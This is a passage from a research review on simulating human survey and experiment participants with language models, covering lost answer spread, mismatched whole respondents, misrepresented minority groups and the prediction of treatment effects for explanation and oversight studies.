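Much of the collapse appears to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues asked small models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the distance between the requested and actual proportions. In three model families, the average distance was about 0.20 before assistant training and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 after it. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, it rose at every stage of that training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on computer code without instructions did not have this effect. These results fit Anthis and colleagues' argument that assistant training makes models worse at simulating people. But the raw models also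 did poorly at the task, so assistant training seems to have made an existing weakness worse.

Raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, hardly helps. In one case GPT-4o favored one answer so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2. Jang and colleagues did better by shuffling the answer options and rewording the question from call to call, which cut the distance on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. This is an easy improvement for anyone who needs individual answers, but the distance is still well above 0.22.

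Newer models may be better at random draws. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of attempts. GPT-5.4's most common answer was 73, at only 11%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, answered 47 every time. Jang and colleagues did not test these newer models on the Pew questions. But GPT-5.4 kept only 24% of the spread in Singapore, so being less predictable with random numbers was evidently not enough to match the spread of human answers.

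In other comparisons, too, asking models to describe the spread of answers worked better than simulating individual answers. When Chen and colleagues asked their four models for a probability for each answer, still with a persona, the gap on American attitudes fell from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02. Doudkin found that asking directly about the population gave an average error of 6.3 percentage points against the published figures, compared with 12.4 for simulated people, and was more accurate in all nine comparisons.

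Doudkin concludes that a match between simulated people's totals and a published survey does not show that the model has simulated anyone if a question that involves no simulation can produce such a match more easily.

He also points out that the models may have memorized the published results. To check, he calculated unpublished figures for three narrow demographic groups. Neither simulating people nor asking the model directly did better than repeating the national results. Three groups is a small sample, but the result is relevant to interpretability studies because a new explanation has no published ratings to memorize either. Asking a model for a distribution also produces no individual respondents, so a researcher might learn that 30% of users would find an explanation confusing, but not whether those are the users who go on to make mistakes.

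Training a model on survey data is another possible remedy. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites studies in which such training brought simulated distributions closer to human ones. It also cites a study in which a model trained on an American survey filled in missing answers well but did less well on questions the survey had never included.

### Whole respondents

A simulated sample can match people perfectly on every question and still consist of people who do not exist. Suppose a study asks participants whether an explanation made sense to them and whether they would rely on it. Half of the human participants say yes to both and the other half say no to both. A simulation then answers each question by tossing a coin:

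| Made sense? | Would rely on it? | Humans | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | 50% | 25% |

On each question, 50% of both samples say yes, so the averages and spreads match and the total variation distances are zero. Yet half of the simulated participants give a combination of answers that no human gives. A researcher using the simulated sample would conclude that understanding an explanation is unrelated to relying on it, when in the human sample everyone who understands the explanation relies on it and no one else does.

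Simulations have gotten the relationships between answers wrong. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of immigration questions was linked in human answers from Singapore and in simulated ones. The correlation between the two sets of links was 0.28 with resets and 0.42 without, where a perfect match would give 1. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) simulated the answers of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries to 15 attitude questions. The human answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the simulated ones along about five, as if the model had applied a simple rule to a few facts about each person.

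How much a mismatch in spread matters depends on the language model and on what the researcher wants to know. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) trained a statistical model on simulated respondents to predict performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real people. With data from four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it predicted as well as a statistical model trained on human data. It did worse with data from most of the other language models.

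Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that compares whole people. They treat each person's complete set of answers as a point, and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. On an ordered scale, the difference is the gap as a fraction of the scale's length. On a question with unordered options, it is 0 for the same answer and 1 for different ones. They then find, for each human, the nearest simulated person. The *respondent coverage gap* (RCG) is

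RCG = *d*₉₅(H→G) / *d*₉₅(H→H).

Here H is a set of humans and G is an equally large set of simulated ("generated") people. *d*₉₅(H→G) is the 95th percentile of the distances from each human to the nearest simulated person, so 95% of humans have a simulated person at least that close. *d*₉₅(H→H) is the same percentile for distances to the nearest other human. An RCG of 1 means that the simulated people match the humans as well as a second group of humans would. An RCG of 1.2 means that the poorly matched humans are 20% further from their nearest simulated person than they would be from their nearest match in a second group of humans.

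This measure can't detect the mismatch in the two-question example, because the coin tosses still produce plenty of simulated people who say yes to both or no to both, so every human has an exact match. With ten such questions, the tosses would come up all yes only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so few humans would have a close match in a simulated sample of ordinary size.

Kumagae and Kaneko drew 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents, the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 ANES (5,453 people). They divided the respondents into overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, defined by up to eight attributes, and compared 100 humans with 100 simulated people in each group. They ran six models in September 2026: GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt included up to three of the simulated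 person's earlier answers, so the models had some chance to be consistent.

For comparison, they also generated people with simple statistical methods. One method drew each answer independently from the distribution of human answers to that question, like the coin tosses above. Another used a *Gaussian copula*, a standard statistical model that reproduces the share of people choosing each answer and how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

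| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of humans | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from human answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six language models did worse than independent draws, which make no attempt at all to keep a person's answers consistent.

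The comparison favors the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same humans they used for the test. To check whether this mattered, they also fitted the methods to 100 other people from the same group, where the group was large enough. The copula's score on the World Values Survey rose from 1.05 to 1.09, and the language models still did worse than every statistical method, apart from a virtual tie between Llama 3.3 70B and independent draws on the ANES. Even in this check, the statistical methods were fitted to human answers from the group, while the language models were given none. A copula can't be used without human data, but someone who already has answers to the same questions from 100 members of the group would probably do better with one than with these language models.

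The last row of the table shows how much of the problem comes from the answers to individual questions. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers until the share choosing each option matched the human share. On the World Values Survey, this removed between 30% and 50% of the score's excess over 1. The rest comes from how the models combine one person's answers to different questions. Generating more simulated people is a poor remedy, because the three models tested with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 humans still scored between 1.09 and 1.13. By extrapolation, reaching 1 would take at least half a million.

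Larger models and more reasoning helped somewhat. In a test on a smaller selection of groups, independent draws scored 1.16 on the World Values Survey and 1.27 on the ANES (lower is better). GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.27 and 1.39, and the full GPT-5.4 scored 1.20 and 1.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Flash-Lite on the ANES, from 1.36 to 1.25, but did slightly worse on the World Values Survey. Letting GPT-5.4 nano reason at length lowered its scores to 1.21 and 1.25, and much of the gain came from the first small amount of reasoning. Extra reasoning made little difference for gpt-oss-20b.

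The larger models' simulated people also clustered more closely around typical respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko reversed the comparison and measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest human. For GPT-5.4 on the World Values Survey, that distance was 0.69 times the normal distance between humans, compared with 0.99 for the nano version. The larger model's simulated people were individually more believable, but unusual humans still had no match among them.

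The main test showed the models at most three of a person's earlier answers. Showing every earlier answer lowered the RCG for all six models on both surveys. In two of the twelve cases, the RCG fell clearly below the score for independent draws. No model did better than the copula in any of these tests.

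## Minority views and group identities

Simulated samples represent some groups less accurately than others. In a study of Singapore that Lam and colleagues cite, silicon sampling was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

Three separate failures can produce such a result. Suppose 70% of people under 65 find a bank's explanation clear, but only 40% of older people do. First, a language model with no persona prompt might call it clear 72% of the time, so its default answers resemble those of the younger group. Second, when told to answer as a 70-year-old, the model might drop only to 68%, or rise to 80%, because the persona prompt moves its answers too little or in the wrong direction. Third, the model might match the 40% average but stereotype older people, with every dissatisfied respondent complaining of being bad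 with computers, when real older people have a dozen different complaints.

### Whose answers a model gives by default

The best-known study of default answers is from 2023, and its models are long out of date. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 Pew survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the answers with those of 60 American groups, scoring each question as

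match = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of answer options and *W* is how many steps along the scale the average answer would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67 and one that always picks the last scores 0.

All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, a raw text predictor, with its text-davinci-003, which had been trained further on human feedback.

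| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matched every group in the table less well, but the decline was largest for conservatives and the poor, so it matched liberals better than conservatives and the rich better than the poor. Part of the general decline comes from the loss of spread described in the last section, since text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. All nine models poorly matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers.

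A researcher can't remove this slant with one fixed correction, because it changes with the subject. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

A model can also resemble a political group for nonpolitical reasons. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models vote on 47 proposals without a persona. Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B each supported all but four, which put them closest to the center-left and liberal groups. But a model that agrees to nearly everything will resemble whichever groups supported the most proposals.

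### What a persona prompt changes

Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. They described each group in three ways and kept the description that worked best for each question. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that the models had matched less well at first were still matched less well.

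More recent results are no better. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that prompting models with personas that had several attributes did not consistently improve overall performance on World Values Survey questions. The prompts had the largest effects on a few questions and in small groups, where they could shift errors from one group to another without changing the total much.

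In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) simulated 1,905 respondents to a 2017 German election study. They gave GPT-3.5 (the same text-davinci-003) each person's demographics, party identification and views on issues such as immigration, and asked how the person had voted. The model was right 46% of the time. It predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left and too few for the free-market FDP and the far-right AfD, but its totals for the two largest parties were about right.

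Multiparty elections are harder to predict than American ones, but that explains only part of GPT-3.5's failure. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well a model identifies a party's voters without mislabelling other people. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.3 for the AfD and the FDP. A conventional statistical model using the same facts scored more than 0.5, though it had the advantage of being fitted to these respondents' votes.

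GPT-3.5 relied heavily on party identification, but only half of FDP and AfD voters identified with the party they voted for. It also used cues that the survey did not support, such as treating women as more likely to vote for the Greens or the Left. It correctly predicted that people who wanted less immigration were less likely to vote Green, but not that they were more likely to vote AfD. When the same team simulated voters across the European Union in 2024, the predictions again differed greatly from the polls and the election results, according to LMU Munich.

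A persona prompt can also fail by creating differences between the wrong groups. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) divided World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and retrained versions of some of them, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. One score measured how close each group's simulated answers were to its real ones. Another, called structure, measured whether the pairs of groups that differed most in reality also differed most in the simulation. Structure is a rank correlation, so 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

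Across 164 tests, the models' median score was 0.83 for accuracy and 0.06 for structure. High accuracy was easy to get, since giving every group the same average human answer scored between 0.85 and 0.92 and did at least as well as the models in 157 of the tests. In nine tests of unmodified models, the simulated groups differed from each other more than the real ones did, but only one of the nine had a structure score above 0.1. Making models respond more strongly to personas would therefore not be enough to produce high structure scores.

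The figure of 0.06 may somewhat understate the models' performance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finer categories leave fewer human respondents in each group, which makes the human figures less stable. Chance differences between small groups would lower the structure score of even a perfect simulation.

### Flattened and stereotyped groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, asked whether a persona prompt produces what members of a group say or what outsiders imagine they would say. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 American identities. Some answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as members of a group they did not belong to. The researchers then checked which set of answers was closer to those of four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard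 Vicuna Uncensored 7B).

Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per question. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons in total, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 for non-binary people but only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

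The models' answers were also more alike than those of real group members on nearly every measure. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When simulating non-binary people, for instance, the models often described others ignoring their pronouns. Real non-binary people brought up complications that the models missed. One used both "he" and "they", and another mentioned misconceptions about who counts as non-binary.

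Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, studied caricature, which they define as text that is recognizably about a persona and exaggerates what is typical of it at the expense of the topic. They had GPT-4 write forum posts and interview answers as 15 personas, with 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. Their measure of exaggeration is

(*s*(persona and topic) − *s*(topic only)) / (*s*(persona only) − *s*(topic only)),

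where *s* is how far a text leans toward words typical of the persona and away from words typical of the topic. A score of 0 means the text reads like an unspecified person discussing the topic. A score of 1 means it reads like the persona with no topic at all, as when a simulated non-binary person, asked about computers, writes mostly about identity.

In forum posts, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for caricature. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. The measure compares GPT-4's texts only with other GPT-4 texts, so it can't show how far they were from what real people would write. It also misses some stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, even though GPT-4 had her praise a new vacuum cleaner when no topic was given.

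### Causes and remedies

Wang and colleagues trace the outsider's perspective to the training text. Web pages seldom record who wrote them, and when a page mentions "a blind person", the writer is often someone else. If so, names should work better than labels, because people's names appear beside what they write. The researchers tested this by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre". Simulated Black men and women then usually sounded more like real group members, with some exceptions for Llama-2, but names helped less for White people. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, though a name may also suggest age or class. Using names is only a partial remedy, and many identities, including disability, do not show in a name.

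Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. They argue that training a model to predict text rewards it for giving the likeliest answer. But suppose 70% of writers in a group agree with a statement and 30% disagree. A model that gives "agree" a probability of *q* has an average training loss of

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

If 70% of people hold a view and a model gives that view probability *q*, the model's cross-entropy is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at *q* = 0.99. Training a model to predict text therefore favors matching the real split over nearly always giving the majority view. Assistant training, which comes later, is a more likely cause of a bias toward the majority, given the losses that Jang and colleagues measured after it.

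This training may also explain part of the slant in default answers. Santurkar and colleagues note that the people who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. OpenAI has not said publicly who rated answers for the models in the study, so the link is circumstantial. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the raw text predictors, so feedback does not always shift a model toward the same groups.

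Ku tested refusal training, which teaches a model to decline sensitive requests. The study compared three models on the Taiwanese survey with versions edited to remove their tendency to refuse. The spread here is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Spread, original | Spread, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
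| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Removing refusal training improved accuracy in none of the models and restored spread in only one, which suggests that refusal training isn't the main problem. On Taiwan's sovereignty, the most sensitive question, Gemma improved from 12.0% to 18.5% while gpt-oss fell from 28.2% to 18.6%. The removal leaves the rest of the assistant training in place and may itself damage the models, so assistant training as a whole could still be the problem.

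The wording of the persona prompt can make models exaggerate or understate differences between countries. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, gave four open models the same questions with three kinds of persona, and measured the differences between countries as a percentage of the real differences. When the prompt said only that the person was born and lived in a country, the figure was between 184% and 501%, an exaggeration to the point of caricature. With long profiles covering personality, beliefs and lifestyle, it was between 14% and 59%. The models and questions stayed the same, so the prompts must have caused the change.

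Long profiles are therefore not a simple fix for caricature. They flattened the differences between countries, perhaps partly because Chae and colleagues drew the details without regard to where the person lived. One-line personas expanded into profiles scored better, at 44% to 99%. But the measure covers only the size of the differences, so a simulation that swapped two countries' answers could still score 100%.

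A model may also override the profile it is given. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites a study in which models sometimes replaced a persona's stated position with the attitude stereotypically associated with its demographic group. If a researcher specifies an elderly participant who is good with computers, the model might still portray someone who finds them confusing.

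Other remedies have had limited success:

- **Higher temperature.** Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4. Its answers became partly nonsensical before they were as varied in meaning as human ones.
- **Training on a country's survey answers.** da Silva and colleagues trained six models toward German or Mexican answers. Mexican training moved the average simulated answer closer to the real Mexican average, but did not improve the differences between groups within Mexico.
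- **More specific topics.** Cheng and colleagues found less caricature as topics became narrower, which is encouraging for studies that ask about one particular explanation.
- **Personas without demographic labels.** For researchers who only want varied reactions, Wang and colleagues found that random personal details gave as much variety as race, gender or age, and usually more. Even astrological signs worked well for one model.
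- **A person's other answers.** In Ku's Taiwanese data, a statistical model using only demographics was right 47.0% of the time, against 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Adding each person's answers to 28 other questions, and using a more flexible statistical model, raised accuracy to 58.3%. Demographic labels evidently carried little information about individuals, so better prompts built from them could not have helped much.

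Doudkin suggests correcting simulated groups with human data. In an exploratory analysis of 30 groups, the simulation seemed to contain some information about which groups would score higher, but its overall levels were biased. Adjusting them using groups with known human answers could reduce the error. Da Silva and colleagues found little structure, however, so a researcher should check that the simulation ranks the groups correctly before correcting the levels.

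### Small groups in explanation and oversight studies

None of these studies had people read explanations of AI systems or judge debates, so applying their findings to such work requires inference. Suppose an explanation misleads half of a group that makes up 8% of a system's users, and 5% of everyone else. It then misleads 8.6% of users overall. If the simulated members of the group respond like everyone else, a study will report 5% for both the group and users overall. The overall figure is off by less than four percentage points, which many researchers would accept, but the figure for the group is off by 45 points.

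Small human studies can miss the group too, since a random sample of 28 people has about a one-in-ten chance of including nobody from it. But a researcher who suspects a problem can recruit more members of the group, whereas simulating more members would probably repeat the same mistake.

The risk is smaller when a study uses participants only to measure something. Wang and colleagues found no sign of the outsider's perspective when they asked for judgments such as whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to people's or models' answers.

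Mismatches between simulated and real groups are a greater risk in debate experiments, because these often measure whom a false argument persuades. Simulated judges from different groups may well differ in how easily such arguments persuade them. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* cites one study in which an assigned identity changed how models responded to evidence, and another in which simulated demographic groups differed in their susceptibility to misinformation. If those differences match real groups as poorly as the ones in *Population Fidelity*, a simulated study could find that a false argument persuades mainly the young when it actually persuades mainly the old.

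## Do simulated people react as people do?

Surveys measure what people think, but studies of explanations and oversight usually measure what changes people's beliefs or improves their performance. A researcher might give an explanation to only half of the participants, then compare how well the two groups predict the model's output. A debate experiment may compare a judge's beliefs before and after the arguments. Both measure a *treatment effect*, the average difference in response caused by showing people one thing and not another.

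A stand-in can get the answers wrong and the effect right, or the reverse. Here are invented figures for how often people and two models playing people correctly predict a chatbot's answers:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Model A | 80% | 86% | +6 points |
| Model B | 63% | 62% | −1 point |

Model A is 20 points too high in both conditions, so its errors cancel when one condition is subtracted from the other. Model B is never more than four points off, which makes it much better for polling, but a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the explanation does slight harm. Comparing a model's survey answers with people's therefore can't show whether the model will get effects right.

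*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) used GPT, Claude and Gemini models to simulate people's responses to 11 interventions. The outcomes included beliefs, actions and support for policies. Models that reproduced people's answers well did not necessarily reproduce the effects of the interventions. Ranking countries by the models' accuracy on answers also gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy on effects.

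The narrow spread of simulated answers can inflate effect sizes, because researchers often report effects in standard deviations to compare studies that used different scales. Suppose an explanation raises human ratings by 0.2 points and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The effect is then 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. A simulation could reproduce the 0.2-point increase, but if it kept only 24% of the human spread, as GPT-5.4 did in Singapore, the effect would be 0.83 standard deviations, which is large. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the simulated effect by a human standard deviation from an earlier study.

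### Predicting the results of survey experiments

In *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer (2026) published an unusually broad test of simulated reactions. They built an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. All the experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers who ran them filed their plans before seeing the results, which makes it harder to report only the effects that worked.

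The simulation used GPT-4, from 2023, and went roughly like this:

1. Describe a hypothetical American to the model.
2. Add the material that one group in the real experiment saw, such as a message about vaccination, followed by the survey question.
3. Have the model estimate how that person would respond.
4. Repeat for other people and for the other conditions.
5. Average the responses in each condition and subtract one average from the other.

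Suppose simulated people who read the message rate their willingness to be vaccinated at 5.4 out of 7 on average, and those who did not read it rate theirs at 5.0. The predicted effect is then 0.4 points.

The predicted effects were strongly correlated with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different archive of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The *Nature* version also reports a high correlation for studies that had not appeared when the model's training ended, so GPT-4 was doing more than remembering results. Well-known open models also predicted the effects well.

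GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. Combining its predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who did not co-write the study. GPT-4 and the forecasters evidently make somewhat different mistakes.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in an earlier test on a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions (*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*). GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, the older model, was 0.07. Because neighboring generations can differ this much, a result from one model is weak evidence about the next.

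These correlations are less useful to interpretability researchers than they look. An archive of 70 experiments on different subjects contains some treatments that do a great deal and others that do almost nothing, and telling these apart is fairly easy. Someone comparing four versions of one explanation method has to rank effects that are all similar. If each prediction is the true effect plus an unrelated error, the correlation is

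*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *e* that of the errors. With *s* at 0.20 and *e* at 0.12, the correlation is 0.86. If the true effects are closer together, with *s* at 0.05, the same errors bring it down to 0.38.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 *megastudies*, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, often for the same purpose. These resemble a comparison of explanation methods more closely than the experiments in the main archive do. Across the megastudies' 606 effects, the correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. So a researcher choosing between similar explanations should expect GPT-4 to do worse than it did on the main archive, but may not have a better forecaster.

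Hullman and colleagues consider a good record of this kind only "heuristic" support for simulating a new experiment. Survey experiments with short texts are related to studies of explanations, but few ask participants to learn how an unfamiliar system behaves.

### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Bickley puts the exaggeration at about a factor of two. This is compatible with a high correlation, because correlation ignores the overall size of the predictions. Suppose four explanations improve people's ability to predict a model by the following amounts, in percentage points:

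| Explanation | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 3 | 6 |

The correlation is 0.95, and the simulation correctly separates the two good explanations from the two poor ones. But the average simulated effect is double the real one. Measured by squared error, the simulation is no better than predicting that every explanation has zero effect. The simulation's squared errors add up to 4 + 1 + 25 + 16 = 46. Predicting zero would give errors of 1, 2, 4 and 5 points, and their squares also add up to 46.

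*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models overestimated effects by a factor of two to ten, so halving the simulated effects would not reliably correct them. The studies it cites also found that models got the direction of significant effects wrong between 10% and 32% of the time, which rescaling by a positive number cannot fix.

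One possible cause of GPT-4's exaggeration is that a language model processes every word of a message, while many paid participants skim. Suppose an explanation helps careful readers by four points and does not help skimmers at all. If half of the participants skim, the real average effect is two points, but a simulation made up entirely of careful readers would show four. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the exaggeration, but it is a particular worry for long explanations, which people are more likely to skim.

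Inflated effects, like lost spread, make pilots with simulated people underestimate how many participants a study needs. If a study needs 256 people per group, a pilot that doubled the expected difference would lead researchers to recruit 64, and a study of that size would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding the real effect. If the simulated answers also had only 24% of the human spread, the pilot would lead them to recruit four people per group.

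Researchers can also ask a model to forecast a study's effects directly, without simulating people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models read the registered plans of studies and forecast 889 effects from 39 papers. The results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Among effects that could be put on a common scale, the best model's forecasts had a median error of 0.054 standard deviations and were substantially better than forecasts of zero or of the average effect in other papers.

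An error of 0.054 is small for most purposes, since an experiment would need about 5,500 people per group to detect a difference of that size. The average error was higher, at 0.093. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was about 0.15, so a few forecasts must have been far off. Vivalt's results fit the pattern in opinion surveys, where direct questions about a population worked better than simulating its members. But her results don't show that direct forecasts beat simulation, because the studies and models differ from those in the *Nature* paper.

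### Subgroups and field experiments

Researchers often want to know whom an explanation helps. If it improves novices' predictions by eight points and experts' by two, there is an *interaction* between explanation and expertise: the effect of one depends on the other. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The original experiments had 618 main effects (overall effects of one factor) and 138 interactions. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the effect sizes.

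The original experiments may account for part of that gap. In a simple design with four equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so a published interaction is more likely to be a fluke than a published main effect. Even a perfect imitation of people would not reproduce flukes. Still, a researcher who wants to learn whether novices and experts react differently has little reason to trust GPT-4's answer.

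Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted effects fairly well across American demographic groups, and somewhat more accurately for White and Republican samples. The political difference is surprising because Santurkar and colleagues had found that an earlier OpenAI model's default answers resembled those of liberals more than conservatives. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a model that resembles a group's opinions may not predict how that group reacts.

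A simulation that is accurate within each group can still be wrong about the difference between groups. It might correctly find that a worked example helps both novices and experts more than a bare statistic, but miss that the example helps novices more. Two groups' reactions often differ by less than the effects of two treatments do, so an error too small to change the ranking of treatments can completely hide the difference between groups.

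The evidence on field experiments, which test people in their ordinary surroundings, is harder to interpret. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which a language model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments, mostly from economics, with about 78% accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports the same accuracy but gives the number of experiments as 319, and adds that GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes. The model did worse on studies about gender and on studies outside Western countries.

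Choosing an outcome is easier than estimating an effect. If 70% of published experiments find that the treatment worked, always answering "it worked" will be right 70% of the time. In that case 78% is only a modest improvement, though it would be a considerable one if the outcomes were more evenly divided. The weakness on gender and non-Western studies is probably the more useful finding for anyone who plans to simulate the users of a system deployed worldwide.

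### Wording and the order of answers

The wording of a question and the order of its answers also affect responses, usually without the researcher wanting them to. A faithful stand-in would change its answers when, and only when, people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports cases where models failed to shift when people did. Jang and colleagues got more varied answers from GPT-4o by shuffling the options and rewording the questions, so some of the model's apparent certainty must have depended on how they had asked.

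A preference for one position in the list of answers harms a comparison most when it is so strong that the explanation can't change the answer. If a simulated participant always picks the first option, and that option is "very clear", every explanation will look equally clear and the estimated effect will be zero. Randomizing the order and averaging the results removes the consistent bias toward "very clear", but a model that responds only to position will still show no effect of the explanation.

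Wording is harder to deal with because any two explanations differ in wording. A researcher who finds that simulated readers prefer explanation A to explanation B needs to know whether they are reacting to A's content or to a turn of phrase. One quick check is to write several paraphrases of A that people would find equally clear and have the simulated readers rate them. If those ratings differ by 0.3 points, a 0.2-point difference between A and B is no evidence that A is better.

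### Training on past experiments

Much of this may improve if researchers train models to imitate participants. Kolluri and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American social science experiments. Each record contains the participant's demographics, what they saw, the question and their response. They trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

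Like Santurkar and colleagues, they measured how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and computed this distance separately for each question in each condition. They also measured, as a percentage, how close the model came to each participant's answer.

| Source of answers | Distance from human distribution (lower is better) | Individual accuracy |
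|---|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.219 | 70.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.153 | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained | 0.151 | 69.5% |

Before training, both open models were further from the human distributions than answers spread evenly over the scale. Training reduced Qwen's distance by 26%, to 13% below GPT-4o's. (Kolluri and colleagues give these figures as 36% and 15% in the abstract of the conference version.) They estimate that human answers resampled at random would have a distance of 0.125, so training closed about two thirds of the gap between Qwen's original distance and that level.

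Prompting alone achieved much of this. Asking the untrained Qwen to reason before answering reduced its distance to 0.166, a drop nearly three quarters as large as the one from training. GPT-4o reached 0.161 when the prompt included five people's answers to a similar question.

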